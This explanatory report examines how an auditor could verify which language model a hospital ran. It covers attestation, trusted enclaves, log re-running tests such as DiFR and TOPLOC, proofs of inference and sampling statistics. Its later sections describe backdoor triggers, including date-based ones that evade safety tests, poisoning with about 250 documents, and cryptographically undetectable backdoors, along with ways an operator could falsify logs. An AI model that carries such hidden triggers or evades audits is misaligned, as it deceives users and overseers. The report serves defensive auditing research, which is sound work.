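The roles also suit decisions made before data is sent. Birkholz and colleagues mention a healthcare system that refuses to send electronic records to a machine not known to be in a good state. A second hospital could apply that rule to the first one's server before sharing patient notes.

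### Measuring the weights

A server can pass all these checks while running the wrong model. In the scheme that Fedorkow and colleagues describe, the registers cover the firmware, added drivers, the boot loader, the start-up security policy and whatever the operating system is configured to measure. The list does not include model weights, which the operating system handles as ordinary data and the inference engine opens after start-up has finished. If the hospital replaced the weights file with another model, the start-up registers would not change.

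The hospital can close this gap by having the system measure the weights too. One possible starting point, which Sokolov mentions, is the Linux Integrity Measurement Architecture, an existing tool that can hash files as the system opens them and add the results to a register. At one gigabyte a second, hashing the 60.8 GiB download of gpt-oss-120b would take just over a minute. But Sokolov calls measuring the weights "an engineering commitment not all deployments make today".

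The auditor then needs a reference value to compare with the measurement. For an unmodified open-weight model, the auditor can download the published release and compute its hash. If a contractor has trained the model further, no public copy exists, so the auditor would have to get the reference from the hospital or the contractor. A match would then prove only that the weights are the same as those in the file the hospital or contractor supplied.

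The hospital should also measure the engine, the system prompt and any adapter. But all of these measurements describe what the server loaded, which may differ from what is in its memory now. vLLM has a web address for updating weights in a running engine, which would let someone replace the model after the system had hashed the file. Fedorkow and colleagues aim only to show that a device's software was authentic "when the device started", and leave continuous checks of a running system to other researchers.

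### Sokolov's experiment

Sokolov ran four cases to test how a record of an agent's action could be tied to an attestation quote. He hashed the recorded outcome with a fresh nonce and put the hash in the quote's field for outside data, so that the quote covered both the machine's state and that particular outcome.

| What Sokolov presented | Verdict | A comparable event at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
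| A machine in the expected state and a fresh nonce | Attested | The server runs the declared model |
| A different value in the register that stands for the model | Contested | Someone has swapped the weights |
| An old quote in reply to a new nonce | Expired | The hospital resubmits last month's quote |
| A forged outcome with a genuine quote | Rejected before any verdict | Someone changes the dose in the record of a letter |

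Sokolov pairs three verdicts on the machine (attested, contested or expired) with three on the action (authorised, unauthorised or indeterminate), giving nine combinations. An action is indeterminate if the record is too incomplete to judge it. The most important combination for a distrustful auditor is "authorised, contested", where the operator's log looks proper but the hardware evidence contradicts the operator's claim about the machine. The experiment covered only the three combinations with an authorised action.

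All four cases came out as Sokolov intended, but the test shows only that the parts fit together, as he says. He ran it on a single workstation with a program that emulates a security chip, so no hardware protected the key. The "model" was a made-up value that he entered in register 3, not the hash of a weights file. The action record was also synthetic, and he used a minimal program in place of a full verifier.

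Even with a real chip, the binding would not prove that the model produced the outcome, because the chip signs whatever outcome hash the server's software supplies. An auditor can conclude that the model produced it only if the measured software is known to pass on the model's real output and nobody altered that software after start-up.

Even so, binding outcomes to quotes can reveal whether the hospital keeps one clean server to answer the auditor's challenges while a different machine writes the letters. Quotes alone would not reveal this. If every letter had to come with a quote that covered its text, letters from the second machine would have none, provided the clean server's software refused to sign text that its own model did not write.

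### Trusted execution environments

An auditor who relies on a quote covering a whole server has to trust a great deal of software, including an operating system that the administrator can change while it runs. A trusted execution environment reduces the amount of software the auditor has to trust. It is a region of a processor and its memory that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. The processor encrypts the region's memory, measures the code that starts there, and signs a report of the measurement. An administrator can still switch the region off, but is not supposed to be able to read or alter its contents.

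*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists versions of hardware attestation by Intel, AMD and Arm, and gives the checks a relying party makes: the signature must trace back to the processor's manufacturer, the measurement must match a trusted reference, and the nonce must be fresh.

The first such environments protected single programs and had little memory, so AI models were hard to fit in them. Newer ones protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), according to *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025). But large language models usually run on graphics processors, which need their own protected mode. NVIDIA's H100 has one, but the same paper reported in 2025 that it could not yet extend across several graphics processors. That limit would have ruled out the largest models,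 but not gpt-oss-120b, which fits on a single 80 GB card.

Companies already offer hosted models this way. Bicakci describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model inside an Intel environment and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, the engine and the system prompt. The customer of that service wants protection from the company that holds the machine, and at the hospital, the party under suspicion holds the machine.

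### Attestable Audits

Identifying the model is more useful if the auditor also knows how it performed in a test. Schnabl and colleagues designed a system that links a model's identity to its test results. They assumed that the developer wants to keep its weights secret from the auditor, and that the auditor wants to keep its test questions secret from the developer, who might otherwise train the model on them.

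The system has three stages, each inside a trusted execution environment that they call an enclave:

1. *Preparation, which is optional.* The enclave creates a key, and a signed attestation shows that the key belongs to it. The developer encrypts the model so that only this enclave can open it. The enclave then makes a smaller version by quantisation, which means storing each weight with fewer bits, and signs a statement linking the hashes of both versions.
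2. *The audit.* The developer sends the encrypted model and the auditor sends encrypted test code and questions. The enclave runs the tests and publishes a signed statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model and the tests.
3. *Use.* An enclave loads a model and stops if the hash differs from the audited one. With each answer, the user gets a signed statement linking the model, the prompt, the answer and the test result.

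At the hospital, the third stage would give every letter a receipt. An investigator could check whether a disputed letter came from the audited model, and the hospital would find out immediately if someone had deployed the wrong version by mistake.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model with about 8 billion parameters. They quantised the model to 4 bits to fit it in the enclave. They ran 500 prompts from each of three test sets, which covered multiple-choice knowledge questions, summaries and responses to toxic messages. For comparison, they ran the same model outside an enclave on 4 and on 8 processor cores, and a 16-bit version on a graphics processor.

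| Set-up | Tokens per second | Dollars per 100,000 tokens | Correct on knowledge questions | Toxic responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 cores | 1.84 | 5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | 2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | 3.01 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| Graphics processor, 16-bit | 202 | 0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

The enclave itself slowed the model by only about 10 per cent. It cost 2.2 times as much as the 4-core set-up, mainly because Schnabl and colleagues had to rent a machine twice the size. They report a cost 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, but this figure matches the ordinary 4-core machine (2.61 ÷ 0.12). The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics processor, based on the prices in their table.

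At 1.84 tokens a second, one such enclave would take 31 days to generate the hospital's 5 million daily tokens. The hospital would have to run 32 at once, for about $290 a day, compared with $6 on the graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect that an enclave on a suitable graphics processor could reduce the overhead to about five times, or $30 a day for the hospital, but they did not build one.

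The prototype's test results also show that an attestation can authenticate a measurement without making it more precise. The toxicity rate of 2.4 per cent comes from 12 toxic responses out of 500. With a sample that small, the true rate for similar prompts could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 4.1 per cent.

Schnabl and colleagues say that a developer could use the preparation stage to convince others that an audit of the small version is a valid approximation for the full model. The signed statement proves that the small version was made from the full model, but not that the two behave alike. In their trial, the 16-bit model scored 7.5 percentage points higher on the knowledge questions than the 4-bit model in the enclave. Part of that gap came from answers the scoring program could not read, and without those the 4-bit model scored 57.4 per cent. An auditor who wants to know how the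 deployed version performs should test that version.

### Proof of execution on small devices

Some of the most direct evidence comes from much smaller machines. Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026) point out in *VECODI* that attestation certifies what software a device has installed but doesn't guarantee what the device computes afterwards. A proof of execution adds that guarantee. A verifier sends a challenge and names a function to run. A trusted part of the chip monitors the function, aborts it if anything interferes, and signs the result only if the function finishes. The signature covers the challenge, the program, any input from the verifier and the output.

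Kiri and colleagues built this on a development board for microcontrollers, the simple processors found in sensors and appliances, and used it to classify camera images. It added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07 per cent, to the task, which implies that the whole task took a little over a second. Such chips have only tens of kilobytes of protected memory, so the result does not apply to the hospital's language model. A heart monitor with a small built-in model would be a more likely use.

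### What a valid attestation leaves open

If the hospital installed all of this and everything worked, an auditor could learn which model a server had loaded and, with binding, which letters came from it. But as Bicakci writes, "Remote attestation does not certify that the model made a good decision." If the model wrote 50 mg where the patient needed 5 mg, the attestation would be just as valid, though it would help the investigator rule out a swapped model as the explanation. And if the publisher had released weights with a hidden trigger, the hospital's copy would still match the published hash.

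Attestation also covers only machines that take part. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verifying that declared uses of AI chips are as described from verifying that there are no undeclared uses. The paper is about states and thousands of chips, but the distinction also applies to a single hospital. Even a flawless attestation from the hospital's server provides no evidence about whether there is a second copy of the weights on a laptop.

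The auditor must also now trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the hospital. Birkholz and colleagues warn that if someone compromises the manufacturing process that puts keys into chips, attackers can forge evidence. For most disputes about a hospital letter, relying on the manufacturer is still better, because it has no stake in the outcome. Rival states might disagree. Baker and colleagues name untrusted suppliers as a severe problem for verification that relies on features inside AI chips, and they expect such methods to remain open to circumvention until research progresses substantially.

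To reduce reliance on a single manufacturer, Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several companies' hardware, so that each party can choose which attestation to believe. However, they note that one broken enclave would be enough to leak the secret weights or test questions. With published weights and a public test, the hospital could repeat its audit this way at little risk.

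### When the operator holds the machine

Attestation depends on keeping the signing key from the person being checked. Birkholz and colleagues say that in many cases a device's owner must not be able to extract or modify its keys, because the owner could then forge evidence. They also note that physical possession makes a number of attacks possible, so someone might trust a device on their own premises but not one that belongs to somebody else. An auditor might distrust the hospital's server for this reason.

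Research published in 2025 showed that an attacker with physical access to a machine can defeat the guarantees of widely used trusted execution environments. The chip makers replied that such attacks fall outside the products' stated threat models. This is consistent with the products' main use in cloud data centres, where the customer worries about the provider's software and staff, while guards and locked doors limit who can touch the hardware. Kiri and colleagues also exclude physical attacks, following the usual assumptions for their type of chip. Schnabl and colleagues do claim that memory encryption keeps data from physical attackers, but an auditor should not rely on that claim without checking the particular hardware against later research.

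How much attestation can show about the hospital's system depends on whom the auditor suspects. It is strong evidence that no mistaken update, and no intruder or contractor working only over the network, has changed the system. It is weaker evidence against tampering by an employee with a key to the server room. The hospital itself can work on the machine in private indefinitely, so attestation mainly makes deception by the hospital harder. An administrator can rewrite an ordinary log in minutes, whereas defeating a security chip takes skills that most hospitals would have to hire.

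An operator who needs to convince a more suspicious auditor has to give up some control of the hardware. The auditor could record the chip's key at installation, so that only that server can answer later challenges. The auditor could then seal the case and inspect the seals without notice. According to Baker and colleagues, tamper-proof server enclosures for large AI data centres still need to be designed and manufactured. The hospital could also move the server to a locked cage in a building run by another company. That would make the evidence more convincing, but patient data would then leave the hospital's premises, and the hospital may have chosen to run the model locally to prevent that.

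## Checking a log by re-running the model

An auditor who would rather not rely on a chip in the hospital's server can re-run the model on another machine with the same weights, request and settings. If the new draft letter clearly differs from the logged one, either the log entry is false or the hospital was running something other than what it declared.

Open weights make this much easier because the auditor can run the same published file. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed an auditing system for models whose owners keep the weights secret, and they note in *Trusting What You Cannot See* that access to the weights makes verification strictly easier.

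### Commit first, sample afterwards

At the hospital, an audit of this kind could work as follows.

1. The hospital gives the auditor a hash of the weights, the version of the inference engine, the type of processor and the system prompt.
2. Every midnight the hospital sends the auditor the root of a Merkle tree covering the day's records. Each record contains the full request, the draft, the settings and the seed, which is the number that determines the engine's random draws.
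3. The auditor picks records at random, and the hospital supplies them with proofs that they belong to the tree.
4. The auditor runs those requests through its own copy of the model and compares the results with the log.

The hospital must commit to its records before it learns which ones the auditor will check. Otherwise it could keep those records accurate and falsify the rest. Jin and colleagues prefer to start checking only after the hospital has made all its commitments, because an auditor who checks along the way may reveal a pattern. If the auditor never asked for weekend letters, for example, a dishonest administrator would learn to make changes on Saturdays. Jin and colleagues trace the idea to a 1999 paper on auditing remote computers that might skip their assigned tasks.

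Checking a letter takes less time than writing it. The engine generates a letter one token at a time, but the auditor already has the whole text and can feed it to the model in one pass to get the model's scores for every position. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, say that this often processes three to five times as many tokens a second as generation. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes training a model partly on untrusted computers, reports checks up to 100 times faster than generation.

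### Why the same request can give different drafts

Re-running a model can produce different text from the log, most obviously because the model samples at random. Recording the seed deals with this. The text can still differ with the randomness turned off, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the result depends on the order of addition.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Real processors keep more digits, but a language model performs billions of additions for each token.

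The order of these additions depends on the type of processor, the software version and how many requests the engine is handling together. The same prompt can therefore produce a different letter when the engine is busy. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, other people's requests can also affect which weights the engine uses.

The differences are tiny, but they can change the choice between two tokens with nearly equal scores, and the rest of the letter then continues from a different word. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that sent one request to a large Qwen model 1,000 times with random sampling turned off and got 80 different answers. An auditor who regenerated each letter and compared the texts would wrongly accuse many honest operators.

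One solution is to remove the variation by using existing software that adds numbers in the same order however many requests it is handling. If the hospital and the auditor both ran it on the same type of processor, the auditor could insist on an exact match. The need for matching processors may become less of an obstacle. *ReplayAudit* (2026) mentions a system called Hawkeye that exactly reproduces the matrix multiplications of NVIDIA graphics processors on an ordinary processor. If the hospital uses standard software, however, the auditor needs a test that allows for rounding differences.

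### DiFR: comparing tokens under a shared seed

Karvonen and colleagues' main test, Token-DiFR, relies on the way many engines make their random draw. The model gives every token *i* in its vocabulary a score, ℓᵢ. The engine then adds random noise and picks the token with the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

Here T is the temperature and gᵢ is a random number that the seed determines. An auditor with the seed can generate exactly the same noise, so any remaining disagreement comes from the scores.

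The auditor feeds in the logged letter and, at each position, subtracts the total for the logged token from the highest total. If the logged token is the auditor's choice, the gap is zero. Suppose the log has "5" where the auditor's calculation gives "50" the highest total. Rounding could explain a gap of 0.01, but is unlikely to explain a gap of 4. The auditor continues from the logged text, not its own choice, so one disagreement doesn't affect later comparisons.

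Karvonen and colleagues tested three open-weight models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, collecting about a million tokens for each set-up. Some set-ups differed only in their processors or software, while others had a deliberate fault. In the set-ups without a fault, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched the re-run exactly. With false alarms limited to 1 per cent, the test almost always detected a model compressed to 4 bits per weight when given 300 tokens, less than one hospital letter. Detecting subtler faults, such as compression of the engine's working memory, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, or up to ten letters.

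The test was weaker when the auditor had to accept several types of processor as legitimate. In that case, the standard version of the test could not reliably detect when the 30-billion-parameter model ran at a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. One legitimate engine also differed from the others about as much as an engine with compressed working memory did. The hospital and the auditor therefore need to agree on which software counts as correct before the audit.

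Without the seed, the auditor can check only whether the model could plausibly have produced a text. Karvonen and colleagues fooled such a test by adjusting the temperature of a compressed model, and the test then did little better than chance. The hospital should not choose the seeds, since it could try a thousand of them and log the letter that suited it best. Instead, the auditor could supply a random number each morning, and the server could compute the day's seeds from it.

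An honest hospital could use the same test to find faults in its own model. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and made its models insert Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. Checking a few dozen letters each night would have a good chance of finding a fault that serious.

### TOPLOC: fingerprints of the model's internal numbers

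A compressed model often picks the same word as the original, so tokens give the auditor limited information. Differences show up sooner in the activations, which are the numbers inside the model. Storing them all would take 8 kilobytes per token for a small model, so *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the 128 largest values from the last layer, once every 32 tokens. It uses the largest values because rounding affects them least. Encoding each set of values as a polynomial produces a 258-byte fingerprint, so the hospital would store about 40 megabytes a day.

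The auditor recomputes the activations and compares them with the fingerprint. A computer stores each value as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much on average.

| What differed between the run and the check | Mismatched exponents out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Only the processors or software | 28 at most |
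| A hidden instruction in the prompt | 67 at least |
| The model itself | 125 at least |

In these tests, TOPLOC rejected no honest runs and accepted no altered ones. But Ong and colleagues had chosen the thresholds after studying their own error statistics, so the result is weaker evidence of how TOPLOC would perform on hardware and changes they did not test. They warn that 8-bit precision is hard to distinguish from 16-bit, and that small edits to a prompt or slight further training are much harder to detect. The method is fast. For a model with 13 billion parameters, they report 0.26 milliseconds per token to make the fingerprints and 81 milliseconds to check them.

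A more serious weakness is that a fingerprint can't show that the model wrote a disputed letter, only that it could have processed the text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that someone can write any text, run it through the right model and record a perfect fingerprint. The hospital's administrator could do this with a letter in which someone had changed the dose. Token-DiFR is better suited to catching the change, because it compares each logged token with the one the model would have picked. Karvonen and colleagues also developed their own fingerprint, which detected 4-bit compression from two tokens, and they recommend using both kinds of test where the stakes are high.

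### AFTune: checking a model the auditor cannot have

If a contractor has trained the hospital's model further and won't release the weights, the auditor cannot run a copy. Jin and colleagues built AFTune, which moves the check to the operator's site. It divides the model's layers into blocks and records the activations that pass between them, and the operator sends hashes of those activations to the auditor. The auditor later chooses a block for attested hardware to recompute, and the hardware reports whether the result matches the record. A single block fits in the hardware's protected memory because it is much smaller than the whole model.

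For two language models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, recording increased response time by 4 to 15 per cent and produced about 1 to 4 megabytes of records per request. The hospital would produce 8 to 38 gigabytes of records a day, roughly 200 to 900 times as much as with TOPLOC. Each check took 6 to 27 seconds.

Jin and colleagues also tried to cheat their own system by looking for the smallest changes to the activations that would alter a model's answer. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, many of these changes were no larger than rounding errors, so no threshold could separate the two. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding errors were thousands of times smaller, and a threshold could separate them. Jin and colleagues doubt that a provider could find such changes while a customer waits for an answer. The hospital would have more time, because it could work on a false record until the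 next hash was due.

### Proofs without re-running

A cryptographic proof of inference lets an auditor check a logged output without re-running the model. The operator's machine turns the whole calculation into equations and produces a certificate that the declared weights gave this output from this input. The auditor can check the certificate without the weights. If the proof also hides the weights, it is a zero-knowledge proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) contrasts this cryptographic guarantee with the statistical one that fingerprints give.

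The main objection to such proofs has been the amount of computation they need. Xia and colleagues cite an earlier system, zkLLM, that took close to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports proving a 4,096-token request to a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, at a cost of 6.4 cents. A proof with this system still takes 41 to 50 times as long as the inference. If the time and cost per token stayed the same, proving all the hospital's letters, about 15 million tokens a day including the patients' notes, would cost roughly $230 a day and occupy four processors around the clock. Proving a sample of 300 letters would cost about $7.

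Solberg's proofs are not zero-knowledge, which matters little for published weights. A larger drawback is that they apply to a version of the model that uses only whole numbers to prevent disagreements from rounding. The hospital would have to run that version, whose most probable token matched the original model's at only 86.3 per cent of positions in one test. Solberg reports about 111 tokens a second on one H100 processor for Anthropic's FlashProve, whose proofs do hide the weights. By default, though, each FlashProve proof checks only the single token that follows an input of up to 1,024 tokens.

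Re-running is usually the better choice when a hospital uses an open-weight model and the auditor has a suitable computer. Proofs make more sense when the weights are secret or many people need to check the same result.

### How many letters to check

Suppose a fraction *f* of the log is false, and the auditor would recognise a false record on checking it. One random check misses with probability 1 − *f*, and *k* independent checks all miss with probability (1 − *f*)ᵏ. The chance of catching at least one false record is therefore

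P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 1 per cent of records are false and the auditor checks 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. The size of the log hardly matters, so 300 checks work almost as well for a year of letters as for a day's. But the chance falls quickly as false records become rarer.

| Share of false records | False letters in a year's log | 300 checks | 3,000 checks | 30,000 checks |
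|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36,500 | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 3,650 | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 365 | 3% | 26% | 95% |

A 95 per cent chance of detection takes about 3/*f* checks. A sample of 300 will therefore probably catch a practice that affects many letters, such as running a cheaper model at night, but is likely to miss occasional falsification. If one of the hospital's 10,000 letters on a single day is falsified (0.01 per cent), 300 checks have a 3 per cent chance of including it, and the auditor would have to check 9,500 to have a 95 per cent chance. If a patient has died, the investigator already knows which letter matters and should check it directly.

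The formula assumes that checking a false record always exposes it. If a check does so only with probability *d*, then *f* becomes *d* × *f*. This matters for methods that test only part of each calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which proves randomly chosen layers of a model, notes that sampling requests and sampling within a request use separate budgets. Suppose the auditor checks one-tenth of the calculation behind each of 300 letters, and the tampering affected only one small part of it. With *d* at 0.1, the chance of catching a fraud that affects 1 per cent of letters falls from 95 to 26 per cent. Swapping the whole model would change every part of the calculation, so the auditor would lose little by checking only one.

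False alarms also limit the check. If the test wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest letters, a sample of 300 will produce about three false alarms, as many as the false letters expected when *f* is 1 per cent. The auditor has to follow up each flagged letter, perhaps by repeating the check on the hospital's exact type of processor.

With open weights, an auditor could check a full year of letters in a little over three days. A letter and its notes come to about 1,500 tokens, and a processor that reads 20,000 tokens a second could get through all 3.65 million letters in that time. At the same false-alarm rate, though, the check would wrongly flag 36,500 letters for the auditor to investigate. The auditor would also receive a year of patients' notes, whereas a sample of 300 letters exposes at most 300 patients. The hospital may care more about that exposure than about the computing time.

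### What a match proves

A match shows that the logged output is consistent with these weights and this input. If the auditor used the shared seed, it also shows that the model would have produced that text, or something very close to it. This is strong evidence that nobody swapped the model or rewrote the draft in the log, and the auditor can accept it without trusting the hospital's hardware.

Because the match only has to be very close, an operator has some room to cheat. If 2 per cent of tokens in an honest 500-token letter can differ from the auditor's choice, a dishonest operator may have about ten places where it could pick a different token without raising suspicion. Karvonen and colleagues found that typically only two or three tokens are possible at such a place, which limits what the operator can write. But if the model gave "50 mg" and "5 mg" almost equal probability, the dose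 could be one of those places. The auditor can reduce this risk by checking the gap for each number in a letter instead of averaging over the whole text.

A match also doesn't show that the request was real. In the system that Jin and colleagues describe, the customer supplies the inputs and can hash them independently. At the hospital, the operator both runs the model and supplies the inputs. Before the midnight hash is due, an administrator could delete the record of a harmful letter, invent a request with different notes, run it through the correct model and log the result, and the auditor would find a perfect match. A hospital could also write its real letters with one model and fill its log with genuine output from another.

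To detect this, the auditor needs evidence from outside the log, such as the letters patients received, although clinicians may have edited them. The auditor could also send its own requests. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes an auditor who sends random requests like any other user and only afterwards demands proof of how the server answered them. At the hospital, a clinician working with the auditor could request letters for invented patients, and the auditor could then check that the log contains those requests and the resulting drafts unchanged. This would also help find requests that were never logged, at least on the routes the clinician used.

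Like an attestation, a re-run cannot show that an output was acceptable. The auditor's copy has the same weights and therefore the same faults, so if the original model gave a wrong dose, the copy would most likely give the same one.

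## Hidden triggers in downloaded weights

Suppose the hospital downloads an open-weight model, confirms that the file's hash matches the published release, and runs the model for a month. It logs all 300,000 requests, an auditor re-runs a sample and finds no mismatch, and nobody reports a harmful letter. The auditor has good evidence of which model wrote the letters. But the hash would also match if the published weights already contained a hidden trigger, because everyone who downloaded the file would have the same trigger.

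In security research, a backdoor is a trigger together with the behaviour it sets off. The simplest trigger is a fixed string of characters. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) also mentions writing styles and sentence structures as triggers. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes models that switch to harmful behaviour when the system prompt gives a certain year, and so pass standard safety tests. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), a trigger can also be short strings scattered through a conversation, or further training of the model.

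### What a monitor can establish

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program's steps and halting it before a forbidden one. He defines such a monitor as lacking the information to predict the program's future steps or the other runs it might have taken. It can therefore enforce, at most, safety properties, which are rules that some "bad thing" never happens. Each run passes or fails such a rule on its own, and any failure shows up after a finite number of steps.

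One of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor only needs to remember whether the program has read a file, and it halts the program if it then tries to send a message. A monitor can't detect a violation of a rule that every user eventually gets access to some resource, because no finite delay proves that access will never come. Adding a maximum waiting time turns that rule into a safety property.

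At the hospital, a filter could block any draft that gives more than 40 mg of a certain drug. If every draft passes through the filter and it detects every such dose, the hospital can promise that no such draft will ever reach a clinician. Because that promise depends on the filter and would hold for any model, it doesn't show whether this model would write such a draft next month. If the filter catches one excessive dose, that disproves the claim that this model never writes them, but no number of months without a catch can prove the claim.

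Schneider contrasts monitors with compilers and theorem-provers, which examine a program's code to draw conclusions about all its possible runs. The hospital has the model's weights, which are the equivalent of the code, but no known method can work out from a large language model's weights what it would do with every possible input.

### Claims that compare one run with another

Some claims about a model concern more than one run. Suppose the hospital claims that a patient's HIV status never affects letters to employers. A single letter can't show whether this is true, even if it never mentions HIV, because the claim is false only if the model would have written a different letter for the same patient with a different status.

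*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) studies claims that are true or false of the whole set of runs a system can produce. Its main example is noninterference, the rule that commands from users with a high security clearance have no effect on what users with a low clearance see. Another example is a limit on the average response time across all runs, since whether one slow response is acceptable depends on how fast the others were.

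Checking the HIV claim requires two runs, and the hospital's log normally contains only one of them. With open weights, the auditor can produce the other by changing the HIV status in a logged request and running both versions with the same seed, on software that removes rounding differences. If the two letters differ, the claim is false. Clarkson and Schneider prove more generally that if some fixed number of finite runs is always enough to refute a claim, checking it reduces to checking a safety property of that many copies of the system running side by side. Two copies are enough here, but even a thousand matching pairs would leave other pairs untested.

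To be useful, such a claim also has to limit how much HIV status can change the probabilities of different letters. The claim that HIV status does not affect which letters the model can write is trivially true of a language model that samples from its whole vocabulary, because every token has at least a tiny probability. That claim could become false if the technical team set the temperature to zero. Clarkson and Schneider describe a simpler case, a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, where nothing determines which. Its possible outputs do not depend on the secret, because 0 and 1 are always possible. A system that always outputs the secret does not have this property, although it never does anything the original system could not have done.

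Comparing outputs can also reveal a hidden trigger, because adding an irrelevant phrase to a patient's notes completely changes the letter the model writes. An auditor could demonstrate the backdoor with two runs, one with the phrase and one without, but would first have to find the phrase.

### What a clean month is worth

If *n* independent requests produce no bad outputs, the 95 per cent upper limit on the true rate of bad outputs is about 3/*n*. For the hospital's 300,000 monthly requests, the limit is 1 in 100,000. That is useful reassurance about ordinary letters, but a rate at the limit would still produce an average of three bad ones a month.

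For a backdoor, the relevant chance is that the trigger turns up in someone's request.

| How often the trigger occurs | Chance it appears in a month | Chance it appears in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 request in 100,000 | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 request in a million | 26% | 97% |
| 1 request in 100 million | 0.3% | 3.6% |
| Only when an attacker sends it | None until then | None until then |
| Only after a date two years away | None | None |

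A trigger that can occur by accident will probably appear in the hospital's requests eventually. If an attacker is withholding the trigger, the clean record provides no evidence against it, because the requests are not a random sample of the situations that matter. The record is also weak evidence against a trigger that depends on the date, because all 300,000 requests come from the same month and provide little more evidence than one request would about how the model behaves in other years. An auditor could re-run some of them with later dates in the system prompt, but that only tests for the kind of trigger the auditor thought of.

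Testing every possible trigger is infeasible. A vocabulary of 201,088 tokens allows about 8 × 10¹⁵ three-token sequences, and testing them all at a thousand prompts a second would take about 260,000 years.

The 3/*n* limit also assumes that someone would have recognised a bad letter. If staff and filters together catch a bad letter only with probability *r*, the limit rises to 3/(*n* × *r*). If they catch one in ten, the hospital's limit rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. Some backdoors produce output that is hard to recognise as harmful. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* lists backdoors that steer the sentiment of a text and backdoors that write code with exploitable weaknesses. A letter that recommended one manufacturer's drug a little too warmly would pass the dose filter and probably the clinician, so the month in which the hospital found no bad letters might still contain triggered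 ones.

### How few poisoned documents suffice

An honest publisher can release a backdoored model, because developers train models on text from the public web, which outsiders can edit. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities measured how much text an attacker would have to add (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed into the training data 100, 250 or 500 documents intended to make a model write gibberish after a trigger.

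The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest models, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training data. Souly and colleagues found that the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the data. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker needs to control a certain percentage, which would make large models harder to poison.

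The number of poisoned examples also mattered most when researchers trained existing models further. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. Without the trigger, the poisoned models behaved normally and scored about as well on standard tests as models trained on clean data. So if a contractor trains the hospital's model further, the contractor's examples need checking too.

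Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complicated ones might take more poisoned documents to implant. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor that made the model switch languages. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors survive the safety training developers normally do before release. Their largest model was also about a ninth the size of gpt-oss-120b. The results make poisoning look more practical than before, but they are not evidence that any particular published model contains a backdoor.

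### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

A dishonest publisher has more options than an outsider because it controls all of the training. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe a bank that hires a company to train a classifier that sorts loan applications into approvals and refusals. The bank can test the classifier's accuracy on a sample of applications, but this will miss wrong decisions on rare inputs, which the company might have chosen deliberately.

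Goldwasser and colleagues prove two main results. One applies to any classifier and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a component to the classifier that checks whether part of the input is a valid signature, and changes the decision if it is. Without the key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the altered and original classifiers disagree. Like modern cryptography, the proof depends on the assumption that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If a signature were as hard to guess as 128 random bits, each test would have about one chance in 3 × 10³⁸ of setting off the backdoor, so a few million more requests would make no practical difference. Someone who examined the weights might still notice the signature-checking component, which Goldwasser and colleagues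 did not try to hide.

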